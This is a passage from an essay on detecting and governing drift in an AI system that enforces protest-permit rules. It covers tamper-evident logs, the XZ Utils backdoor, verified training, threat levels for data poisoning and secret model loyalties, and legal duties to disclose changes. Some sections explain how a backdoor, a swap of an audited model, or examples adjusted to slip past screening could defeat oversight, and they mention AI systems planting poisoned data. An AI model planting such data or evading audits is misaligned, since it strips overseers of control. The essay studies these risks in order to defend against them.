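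Dilution weakens this effect too. In the main experiments, nearly every example leaned the same way. When the researchers added an equal amount of generic assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still differed significantly from the original on all ten political subjects, while the right-leaning model did so on only two. The permit office would have more than thirty old examples for each new refusal, so the side effects would probably be much weaker than in either model. They might be too small to matter, or just large enough to accumulate over twenty updates. None of these studies tested such a mixture or measured actual permit decisions.

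The maintainers could look for side effects before they train anything. Graham and colleagues put five training examples into the original model's prompt and found that its answers usually shifted in the same direction as the fine-tuned model's, though less. Maintainers could put five of the new refusals into the launch version's prompt and test it on applications for vigils and street fairs. If it became stricter about those, the full update would probably make it stricter still. If its answers stayed the same, that would be much weaker evidence about the update, because fine-tuning sometimes changed answers on subjects that the prompt had not affected.

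Training on each batch of examples as a separate update makes the cause of a change easier to trace, but it could also make the side effects larger. An enforcer trained on sixty refusals alone has no contrary examples to limit the effect. The maintainers could avoid this conflict by training a spare copy on the new batch for testing only, and training the working enforcer on the old and new examples together.

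## Who keeps the records, and can they be trusted?

Replaying old cases and comparing versions both require an accurate record of how the enforcer used to behave, and the maintainers write most of that record. If they have let the threshold for refusals drift, they have a reason to alter the record to hide the change, so a log they can edit undetected is weak evidence.

### A log that reveals later edits

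Maintainers can make a log harder to rewrite by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry. Suppose the permit office's log has four entries, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 10: launch version goes into service | none | 4f2a |
| 2 | March 3: update adds sixty refusals of marches that block traffic | 4f2a | 91c7 |
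| 3 | May 20: system prompt gains a sentence about police concerns | 91c7 | d03e |
| 4 | July 8: safety filter retrained | d03e | 68b5 |

In August, a maintainer changes "sixty" to "six" in entry 2. The hash of that entry becomes a7e0, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 91c7, so anyone who checks the log will see that the two don't match. To hide the edit, the maintainer has to put a7e0 into entry 3, which changes that entry's hash, and then update entry 4 to match. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second. The new log is consistent, but it ends in 2bd9 instead of 68b5.

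Only somebody who wrote down 68b5 in July can tell the difference. The city clerk could write it down without seeing any of the entries, and that one code would be enough to check all four. If the last code she recorded were d03e, the maintainers could still rewrite or delete entry 4 without her being able to tell. They could also keep two logs and show one to the clerk and the other to a court, so the people who hold codes need to compare them.

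A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If the March update added ninety refusals but the log recorded a different number, the chain would protect the false number just as well as the true one. It also can't show that the recorded data produced the recorded weights. The maintainers could log the hash of a training file and the hash of a weights file on the same day, and nothing in either hash would connect the two files.

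### The XZ Utils backdoor

If private logs are weak evidence, the maintainers could publish the whole history instead. XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system, had such a history. Anyone could look up each change to its code, with its date and an account name.

According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the xz project small, useful improvements in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the founder, Lasse Collin, to share control. Tan could change the public code directly by the end of 2022 and published releases from March 2023.

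In February 2024, Tan added a backdoor that would have given an attacker secret control of affected computers. Part of it was in the public history, hidden in files that looked like test data. A note in the same folder, written before Tan's involvement, explained that many such files had no readable source. The script that activated the backdoor was only in the packages that Linux distributors download, not in the public repository. Packages normally contain some extra files, so one more did not look suspicious. The packages also had valid signatures. Collin, who writes as Larhzu, states that Tan created and signed the packages.

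The backdoor was discovered through slow logins, not through the version history. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes noticing that logins on a test version of Linux were using too much computing time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He investigated and warned the public on March 29, five weeks after the first bad release, when the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release systems. If the backdoor had run faster, it might have gone undetected for much longer.

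The XZ Utils backdoor is strong evidence against the claim that an open history is enough. Thousands of people could have read the project's history, but a change in behavior exposed the backdoor. The history was very useful afterwards, and outsiders had a detailed timeline of Tan's work within three days of the warning. The case is harsher than most maintainer-driven drift, because Tan was hiding something and most maintainers who reinterpret a rule are not.

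In another way, the permit office is worse off than a software distributor. A distributor can avoid a doctored package by building the program from the public code, as Arch Linux began to do on March 28. The equivalent for an AI enforcer is retraining it from the published examples, which takes much more work and requires the original model.

### Outside custody and a right to replay

The city could ask an outside body, such as a court or a university, to keep a copy of every version. Storage would be cheap. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) puts one copy of a model with 405 billion weights at about 810 gigabytes, so the launch version and five updates would fit in 5 terabytes. The custodian would also need the prompts, filters and retrieved documents, as well as hardware that can run a model of that size.

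The greater obstacle is that providers keep their weights secret, and a custodian with copies from several companies would attract thieves. The provider could deposit an encrypted file with the custodian and give the key to a court. But somebody should first run a few dozen cases on the deposited version and compare its answers with the live system's, because otherwise the court might open the file years later and find the wrong model.

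Custody of the launch version achieves little if the maintainers decide when anyone may use it. The contract could give every organizer who is refused a permit the right to have her application run on that version, with a deadline for the answer. Each run would cost very little, but unlimited runs would let applicants experiment until they found wording that gets a permit. The city might therefore allow one run per refusal and leave larger tests to a court or an auditor.

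A provider may be able to offer replay without handing over its weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data in it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one exact set of weights. The auditor chooses the test cases only after that, so the provider can't adjust the model to suit them. The provider then proves how the committed model scores on those cases. If the permit office's provider had committed to the launch version on the first day, it could not later have passed off a stricter model as the original.

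For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations on one 512-token text took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. Many permit files would be longer than 512 tokens. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights, and that copy might decide a close case differently from the model in service.

Similar proofs can show which model produced a particular answer, so the city could check that its daily decisions come from the version on record. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys the computation these proofs require. One system needs up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed a text of 2,048 tokens correctly. A newer one, Attestable, handles 53 tokens per second with a model of 31 billion weights.

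### Approvals and signed lists

Many organizations require a second person to approve each change, but at XZ Utils, Tan could add code without anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024). A second reviewer might not have been enough, though. In June 2023, Collin reworked a change that later gave the backdoor a way in. He is also listed as the person who entered a February 2024 change in which a tiny typing error disabled a protective feature, though he may have missed the error.

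Collin could read the code, but someone approving new weights can't read them and would have to rely on the training examples, the labeling guide and a comparison with the launch version. Reviewing the examples for the March update at three minutes each would take three hours. The approver should work for the city and not for the maintainers' manager, who may want the update released by Friday. Requiring approval would sometimes delay urgent repairs.

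The approver also needs to know that the examples under review are the ones the maintainers will use. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that produces a signed list for each training job, modeled on the lists of components that software companies publish. An engineer submits the model, data and settings to a platform, and anyone with the files can later compare their hashes with those on the list. The prototype handles models trained on tables or images, but not language models. Tan's signatures were also genuine, so a signature on such a list shows who vouched for it but not whether that person can be trusted.

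### Checking that a training run was as claimed

The most direct way to check whether given data produced a model's weights is to repeat the training. This would be quick for an update as small as the permit office's. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning a 14-billion-weight model on 2,048 examples in under two minutes. But the city can't repeat the training without the provider's secret weights, and repeating the full training of a large model would be far too expensive anyway.

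Recent methods recompute only a sample of the training. The provider saves intermediate states of the model during training and gives the client their hashes. The client chooses which stretches to recompute only after receiving the hashes. *SciCheck* (2026) makes this choice unpredictable by using random data that is generated after the provider has committed to its record, such as the next block of a public ledger. The recomputed results rarely match the originals exactly, because chips round differently, so the client has to allow a small error.

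Jin and colleagues do the recomputation inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner can't tamper with. The client learns the result without seeing the weights. For the model with 14 billion weights, this added 11 to 28% to the training time and required 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage per 2,048 examples. The method depends on the security of the sealed hardware.

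The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many stretches, or blocks, the cheating affected. If it affected *k* blocks and the client checks a share π of them at random, the chance is roughly

1 − (1 − π)^*k*

If the maintainers secretly trained on the sixty refusals, spread over twenty blocks, checking 10% of the blocks would detect this about 88% of the time, but only 10% of the time if all sixty were packed into one block. Jin and colleagues point out that swapped examples show up where data enters the model, so a client worried about them can concentrate on those blocks. For an update this small, the city could check them all.

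In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) build the record into the training software. Their program adds a signed entry to an append-only log for every update to the weights and rechecks a random few updates. In tests on models with up to 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer. With 1% of updates rechecked, the program caught nearly all tampering on the scale that earlier studies had found effective. It can also check whether a particular example was in the training data, so an organizer could find out whether the office had trained the enforcer on its own earlier refusals of her marches. However, the program runs on the trainer's computers, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the trainer can't forge its behavior.

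Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that assumption but require much more computation. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the permit office's update took 130 steps, the proof would be ready in four to nine hours, and a city could easily wait that long. With the method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if someone swaps in an example from outside the approved set, skips an update or changes a setting.

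No comparable proof exists yet for the initial training of the largest models. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that a working demonstration was about 36 months away and would add roughly 2 to 10% to the cost of training. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, which shapes much of a finished model's behavior.

They also explain that mathematics alone isn't enough, because a trainer who produces all the evidence could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. They therefore propose attaching an auditor's device to the cables between the computers and having the auditor sign the chain of hashes before anyone chooses what to check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has a similar aim. An outside verifier hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out of a data center, and the operator must later show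 that its declared work accounts for that traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had earlier proposed rerunning parts of the training in a data center that both sides trust.

An update with sixty slanted refusals would pass all of these checks if the maintainers had declared the refusals. The checks establish which examples the maintainers used, but somebody still has to read the examples and decide whether they fit the rule.

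### Why screening depends on security

Reading the examples is useful only if nobody can add others afterwards. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson considers insiders, hackers or AI systems that plant data to give a very capable AI a secret loyalty. He distinguishes three levels of protection:

| | Audits of the trained model | Nobody can swap the deployed model or its prompt | Tamper-proof record of all training data |
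|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

Davidson suspects that the leading AI companies are at Plan C. An attacker there would find it easier to fine-tune a separate copy and swap it for the audited model than to poison the data, and better auditing methods can't prevent that. Plan B prevents the swap, but an attacker can still add examples that never reach the people who screen the data. The screeners can be confident that they have seen all the data only under Plan A.

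Even then, an attacker who knows how the screening works can keep adjusting the examples until they pass. Davidson suggests that companies might keep some details from most of their staff. For the permit office, this secrecy conflicts with the case for openness. If the city published its whole screening method, organizers could judge whether it was any good, but a maintainer could also learn how to get around it. The city could publish the rule and the labeling guide and keep the test cases secret.

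Decisions about security also depend on experiments with screening, because these show which measures are worth paying for. If the experiments show that defenders lose without a record of all the training data, companies need to start building the systems to keep one years in advance. In a note he calls rough, Davidson says companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time such attacks could be catastrophic, since AI could do much of the engineering.

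### Legal duties to log and disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they operate. Their providers, and the organizations that use them, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Slow drift can take longer than that. After eighteen months and five updates, the permit office could have deleted its logs of every decision the launch version made, unless another law required it to keep them.

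The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. A city that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.46 would probably not qualify, and the definition doesn't require anyone to consider the combined effect of five such reductions.

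Abraham and Bucknall object that governance rules use terms like "substantial modification" without tying them to measurable changes in behavior. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models include a rough threshold, but it is based on computing power, and fine-tuning on sixty examples uses very little.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as decisions on welfare benefits and visas, and the later one is for AI in regulated products. The list does not mention permits for assemblies, so the duties might never apply to the office.

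Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers in place of the vague terms:

| Trigger | Example | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a set limit | Updated documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing or tools | Logged disclosure within a fixed period |

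The component trigger would work well for the sentence about police concerns, because the maintainers would have to disclose it however small its effect. New weights are not on the list of components, so the sixty refusals would trigger disclosure only if they changed the test results enough. To catch a series of small updates, the law would also have to set the launch version as the baseline. Abraham and Bucknall also expect companies to tune their models to any known set of prompts, and suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret.

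### Contracts that restrict testing

Outsiders may not be allowed to run such tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of service of six of the nine providers in their study restrict or could restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms forbid using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) forbid certain uses by competitors, in language broad enough to cover some testing. Cohere also had the highest percentage score for disclosure, so a company that publishes a lot about its models may still forbid outsiders to test them.

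Five of the six restrictions are therefore a matter of interpretation. A city that tests its own permit system is hardly a competitor, but an auditing firm that also builds AI products might be. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. The city could settle the matter by writing a right to test and to publish the results into its contract, but an organizer who was refused a permit has no contract to negotiate.

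Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for good-faith testing. Testers would qualify if they disclosed their methods, had no commercial aim and notified the provider. Notifying the provider could weaken a test for drift, because a provider that knows when the test will happen can prepare for it.

### When one person controls everyone

The remedies so far assume that someone outside the maintainers' chain of command can demand answers. Suppose the mayor appoints the maintainers, the auditors and the custodian of old versions, and wants fewer protests. Two-person approval then means two signatures from the mayor's staff. The custodian can discard the launch version and the auditors can adopt last month's version as their baseline, and the hash chain might still pass every check.

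The city can make this harder while it still has an independent council. It could print the log's latest hash on every decision letter, so that hundreds of organizers would automatically hold copies of it. A mayor who later rewrote the log would have to explain why it no longer matched their letters. But nobody can recover the log's contents from a hash, so if the mayor refused to open the log, the organizers could prove only that it had existed.

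They would need a body that has the power to open it and that the mayor can't dismiss, such as a national court. Even that body could be misled by a partial record, as the Ombudsman was in the Robodebt case. It would help if the custodian could run old versions itself, without asking the office for an explanation.

Under proposals for verifying AI treaties, a government that distrusts another can insist on putting its own device in the other's data center, and refuse to sign if it doesn't get one. A city's residents can't do that once the mayor has taken control. If nobody arranged beforehand for an outsider to hold the records, only the mayor's own staff could see all of them, and the public would have to hope that one of the staff leaked them.

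## When is a detected change drift rather than a correction?

A city with a trustworthy copy of its enforcer's launch version can prove that the current version decides some applications differently. But a behavioral diff gives the city little help in working out which of those differences to object to.

### Three refusals that look alike

Imagine three possible updates to the launch version. Each makes the enforcer refuse one application that it would previously have granted.

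| Application | Risk and threshold before | Risk and threshold after | Cause of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rival marches in one square | 0.20 and 0.50 | 0.70 and 0.50 | The launch version missed the clash because the applicants spelled the square's name differently; the maintainers fixed this |
| A rally where drones drop fireworks | 0.30 and 0.50 | 0.52 and 0.50 | Nobody held such rallies at launch; two have since ended in injuries |
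| An ordinary march | 0.35 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.30 | The maintainers lowered the threshold |

Most people would want the first two updates and object to the last. But the diff shows the same change for all three, from a permit to a refusal, and each organizer gets a letter stating that serious disorder is likely. The city can't see the numbers in the table. It could ask the enforcer to estimate the risk, but slanted training examples can raise that estimate too, and the ordinary march would then look just like the drone rally.

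Changing one fact at a time helps more. If the city deletes the rival march or the drones from the file, the refusal becomes a permit again. The ordinary march has no such single detail to delete. This test shows which details the new version reacts to, but not whether it should react to them. An enforcer that had learned to refuse one trade union's marches would also change its answer if the union's name were deleted. Somebody has to find out whether the injuries happened to tell that update from the one about drones.

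The diff also can't show whether anyone authorized the change. The British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 public order police powers factsheet* describes a new duty on police to consider the combined effect of repeated protests when deciding whether to impose conditions. *Understanding Your Protest Rights Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a guide by the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen, dates the Act's protest provisions to June 29, 2026. If an AI enforcer had become stricter about weekly marches that summer, it might have been following Parliament's instructions, whereas the same diff from a year earlier would have been a reason to suspect drift.

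### Three signs of drift

*AGI and Lock-in* considers a similar problem, in which an AI system has learned a great deal since it received its goal and some of its judgments have changed. Whether a change is drift or a proper reaction to new information depends on the goal, but the paper gives three reasons to suspect drift. They were meant for systems that learn as they work, but the city can try them on its maintainers' updates.

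One is a contradiction. If the original values were stated clearly enough, any sensible listener would recognize that the new judgments conflict with them.

A British dispute about protests shows that this can work even when the rule is vague. The Public Order Act 1986 lets police impose conditions on a march that they reasonably believe may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community". In June 2023, the Home Secretary made regulations that defined serious disruption, in typical cases, as anything "more than minor". The House of Lords had rejected this change several months earlier, according to the International Bar Association's *Freedom of expression* (2025). The campaign group Liberty sued and won. The Court of Appeal's *Liberty v Secretary of State for the Home Department press summary* (2025) explains that Parliament had let the minister define the phrase, but only within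 its natural range of meanings. "More than minor" fell outside that range because it suggests a fairly low threshold, while "serious" suggests a fairly high one.

The judges could conclude this because the minister had put her reading in writing. Maintainers who lower a threshold through training examples may never write a sentence that a court could compare with the rule. The word "likely" also has a natural range of meanings, which leaves room to lower the threshold in small steps. Few people would say that a 46% chance is plainly outside that range. The contradiction becomes obvious only if staff must treat "a real possibility" as likely under the labeling guide, or if the enforcer estimates the risk at 35% and refuses anyway.

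The paper's next sign of drift uses the earlier version as a judge. The earlier version is given a short, faithful summary of how the later version makes decisions. Drift is likely if the earlier version then concludes with confidence that the later one has broken a rule that the earlier version treated as absolute. The summary has to be short because a full account of what the later version learned might change the earlier version's judgment too.

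The launch version would probably accept "refuses because two rival groups have booked the same square", or a summary that described the drone injuries. It should object to "refuses marches with a one-in-three chance of serious disorder". The city needs to ask whether the later version has broken the rule, not merely whether the launch version would have granted the permit, because two faithful readers of the rule can disagree about a close case. It should also give the launch version summaries of its own decisions. If the launch version objects to eight in a hundred of those, ten objections in a hundred to the current version's decisions are very weak evidence of drift.

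Finally, a judgment is suspect if it depends on something irrelevant by the system's own standards, such as the order in which it received the arguments. This is easy to test, because a permit file with three documents can be arranged in only six ways. Suppose rearranging them moves the estimated risk by up to 0.04 in either direction. The estimate for the drone rally then ranges from 0.48 to 0.56, and the decision changes with the order. The estimate for the ordinary march stays between 0.31 and 0.39, above the new threshold of 0.30, so the enforcer refuses the march whatever the order.

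The order test therefore flags the justified update but not the drift. It detects arbitrary decisions, which are most common in close or unfamiliar cases, but it can miss an enforcer who is consistently too strict.

| Update | Contradicts the written rule? | Launch version rejects an accurate summary? | Decision depends on order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix for double bookings | No | No | No |
| Drone fireworks | No | No | Yes |
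| Lower threshold | Only if somebody states the new threshold | Yes, if the summary includes it | No |

### Who writes the summary?

The launch version's objection looks like the most useful of the three signs for finding a lowered threshold, but it depends heavily on the summary. The maintainers could write that the current version "gives more weight to early signs of trouble", which might be true, and the launch version might well accept it. An opponent of the drone update could write that the current version "refuses rallies whose organizers have no record of violence", which is true but leaves out the injuries.

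*AGI and Lock-in* suggests having limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make the less-informed version object, or letting that version question the later one about its reasoning. This search would make it harder for the maintainers to hide a lower threshold behind a bland description. But a thorough search might also find an accurate but misleading summary of almost any good correction. The city could have the organizer and the maintainers each write a summary, let each side challenge the accuracy of the other's, and show both to the launch version. If its verdict depends on which summary it reads first, a person should decide.

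The launch version may also be wrong. If a fault made it refuse every evening vigil, it might object to a summary saying that the current version allows them. That objection would show only that the two versions disagree, which the city already knew from the diff. The launch version also learned the rule from 2,000 decisions marked by one city lawyer, who may have made mistakes.

When a case can't be settled, the paper proposes that a cautious institution choose an option that may not be the best but is clearly not catastrophic. For example, the permit office could allow the rally without the drones. There may be no such compromise for an ordinary march, because refusing it would itself seriously harm the organizer.

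### The duty to acknowledge a change

American law lets a government agency change its policy but requires the agency to admit the change and explain it.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009). Federal law bans indecent language on the air, but for decades the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had generally tolerated a single swear word used for emphasis. In 2004, after the singer Bono used one at the Golden Globe Awards, the FCC declared that even one could be indecent and that its earlier contrary rulings were "no longer good law". It later applied this policy to two awards shows on Fox, without imposing a penalty. An appeals court found the FCC's explanation inadequate, but the Supreme Court disagreed, 5–4.

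Justice Scalia's majority opinion held that an agency may not depart from its policy silently. It must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position, and it must have good reasons for the new policy, but it doesn't have to prove that these reasons are better than those for the old policy. It must explain the change more fully if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

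Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought an agency should also have to answer the question "Why did you change?" He imagined an official who tosses a coin to decide which side of the road people should drive on. A coin toss might be a reasonable way to make the original choice, but it would be a terrible reason to switch sides 25 years later.

Later decisions have clarified the rule. *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)*, a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, describes a 2020 ruling against the Department of Homeland Security. The department had ended a program that protected some immigrants from deportation, and had not considered how they relied on it or whether to phase it out. The post also discusses a limit on the rule, which is that an agency need not explain a new reading of a statute if a court finds that the statute unambiguously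 supports it. Maintainers might likewise claim that a repair needs no explanation because the rule behind it is unambiguous, but they shouldn't be the ones to decide that.

An agency can also escape the duty if its earlier position was vague. SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* reports that the Supreme Court decided a case about e-cigarettes 9–0 on April 2, 2025. A lower court had accused the agency of a "surprise switcheroo", but the Supreme Court found that the lower court had been too eager to treat ambiguous guidance, full of caveats, as a definite position, as the National Law Review explains. The permit office's maintainers would find this defense harder to use, because the city can run the launch version on the disputed file, which it couldn't do with an old guidance document. If the launch version grants the permit nine times out of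 ten, its position was fairly definite, even if its documentation was vague.

### What maintainers would have to explain

Under a California law, a large AI developer that materially changes its published safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (summarized in Mayer Brown, 2025). This provision would not require a company to explain retraining its model if it left the framework unchanged.

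The permit office's duty would have to cover decisions. A useful notice might read: "From March 3, the enforcer will refuse marches that block a main road for more than an hour. It previously allowed them. Of 1,000 archived applications, 24 that received permits would now be refused. We made this change because marches delayed ambulances twice last year. The council approved it on February 20." The notice should also explain what happens to organizers who have already hired buses for an annual march.

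The rule in *FCC v. Fox* doesn't fit maintainers perfectly. The majority treated a conscious change of course as adequate evidence that the agency believed the new policy was better. But maintainers can also change a system's behavior by accident, and a duty to acknowledge known changes wouldn't cover those side effects. They would also need a duty to look for changes by replaying old cases before each release.

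The FCC also had legal authority to make policy, which the maintainers lack. This is a good reason to hold them to Breyer's stricter standard, and to require the council's approval even when their reasons are good. An agency with a mandate to weigh the risks might be able to justify a change by saying "We now prefer to be more cautious." If the maintainers gave that reason, they would be admitting that they had taken over the council's job.

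### Complying in form only

Maintainers could meet such a duty without telling the public much. Suppose they publish a notice for each of the five reductions in the threshold, with a sensible reason for "a minor recalibration" each time. Every notice is true, but none includes a justification for the total reduction. The U.S. Supreme Court expressly allowed agencies to move in small steps, as the FCC had done. In 1978 the FCC stressed how narrow its power was. In 1987 it stopped limiting enforcement to the words in one comedian's monologue, but still required repetition for swear words used as expletives, and in 2004 it dropped that requirement. Its critics could reconstruct the whole path because it issued written orders along the way. To give organizers the same chance, maintainers should use each notice to report and justify the total change since launch.

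One large retraining creates the opposite problem, because a single reason has to cover too many changes. Suppose the maintainers switch to a new underlying model, and among 1,000 archived applications, 90 permits become refusals and 60 refusals become permits. They say the new model is cheaper and makes fewer factual mistakes. Those are good reasons to switch, but they don't explain why 40 of the new refusals involve ordinary marches with a moderate risk of disorder. The maintainers should have to group similar changes, give a reason for each group, and list any changes they can't explain.

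The maintainers could also have a language model write a plausible reason for every group in a few minutes. But the city can test their reasons in a way that wasn't possible with the FCC's reasons. If the maintainers attribute forty refusals to blocked roads but the enforcer still refuses the same marches on other routes, the explanation is wrong, even if the maintainers believed it. They should file their reasons before the release, so that they can't fit them to the test results.

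### Should the baseline ever change?

All these methods need an earlier version for comparison, and choosing it is partly a political decision. Measuring slow drift from the launch version has a statistical advantage, and making that version the permanent baseline also prevents the maintainers from making a drifted version the new standard. Justice Stevens made a related argument in his dissent in *FCC v. Fox*, where he favored a strong presumption that an agency's first reading of a law reflects the views of the legislature that gave it the job.

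Scalia answered that the "dead hand of a departed Congressional oversight Committee" should not limit the discretion that a statute gives an agency. A permanent baseline has a similar drawback. The launch version has never processed a drone rally and may treat one as an ordinary fireworks display. If the city counts every difference from that version as drift, the drone update and the repair to evening vigils will always be listed as drift. As justified changes accumulate on the list of differences, officials may stop reading it. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that its methods for preventing drift can also block changes that come from reflection and learning, which many institutions would hopefully want. In an extreme case, an institution could halt progress in philosophy to protect its values.

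The city can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the launch version as a permanent baseline and letting the council approve specific departures from it. Suppose the current version decides 70 of 1,000 archived applications differently from the launch version. Of these changes, 25 come from the repair for double bookings and 15 from the policy on drones, both of which the council has approved. The maintainers must justify or reverse the other 30. If the council instead adopted the current version as its new baseline, it would approve those 30 without considering them.

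This arrangement still treats the launch version as the baseline, a status it may not deserve. The council voted for a one-sentence rule, not for the lawyer's 2,000 decisions or the interpretation that the enforcer learned from them. Before the system goes into service, the council could publish the enforcer's decisions on a hundred borderline applications, invite comments and vote on them. It should hear from organizers as well as the police. The British minister consulted policing bodies but not protesters, and although the Court of Appeal found that lawful, a city can consult both. If the council disagrees with some of the hundred decisions, the maintainers can correct the enforcer before anyone uses it as a baseline.
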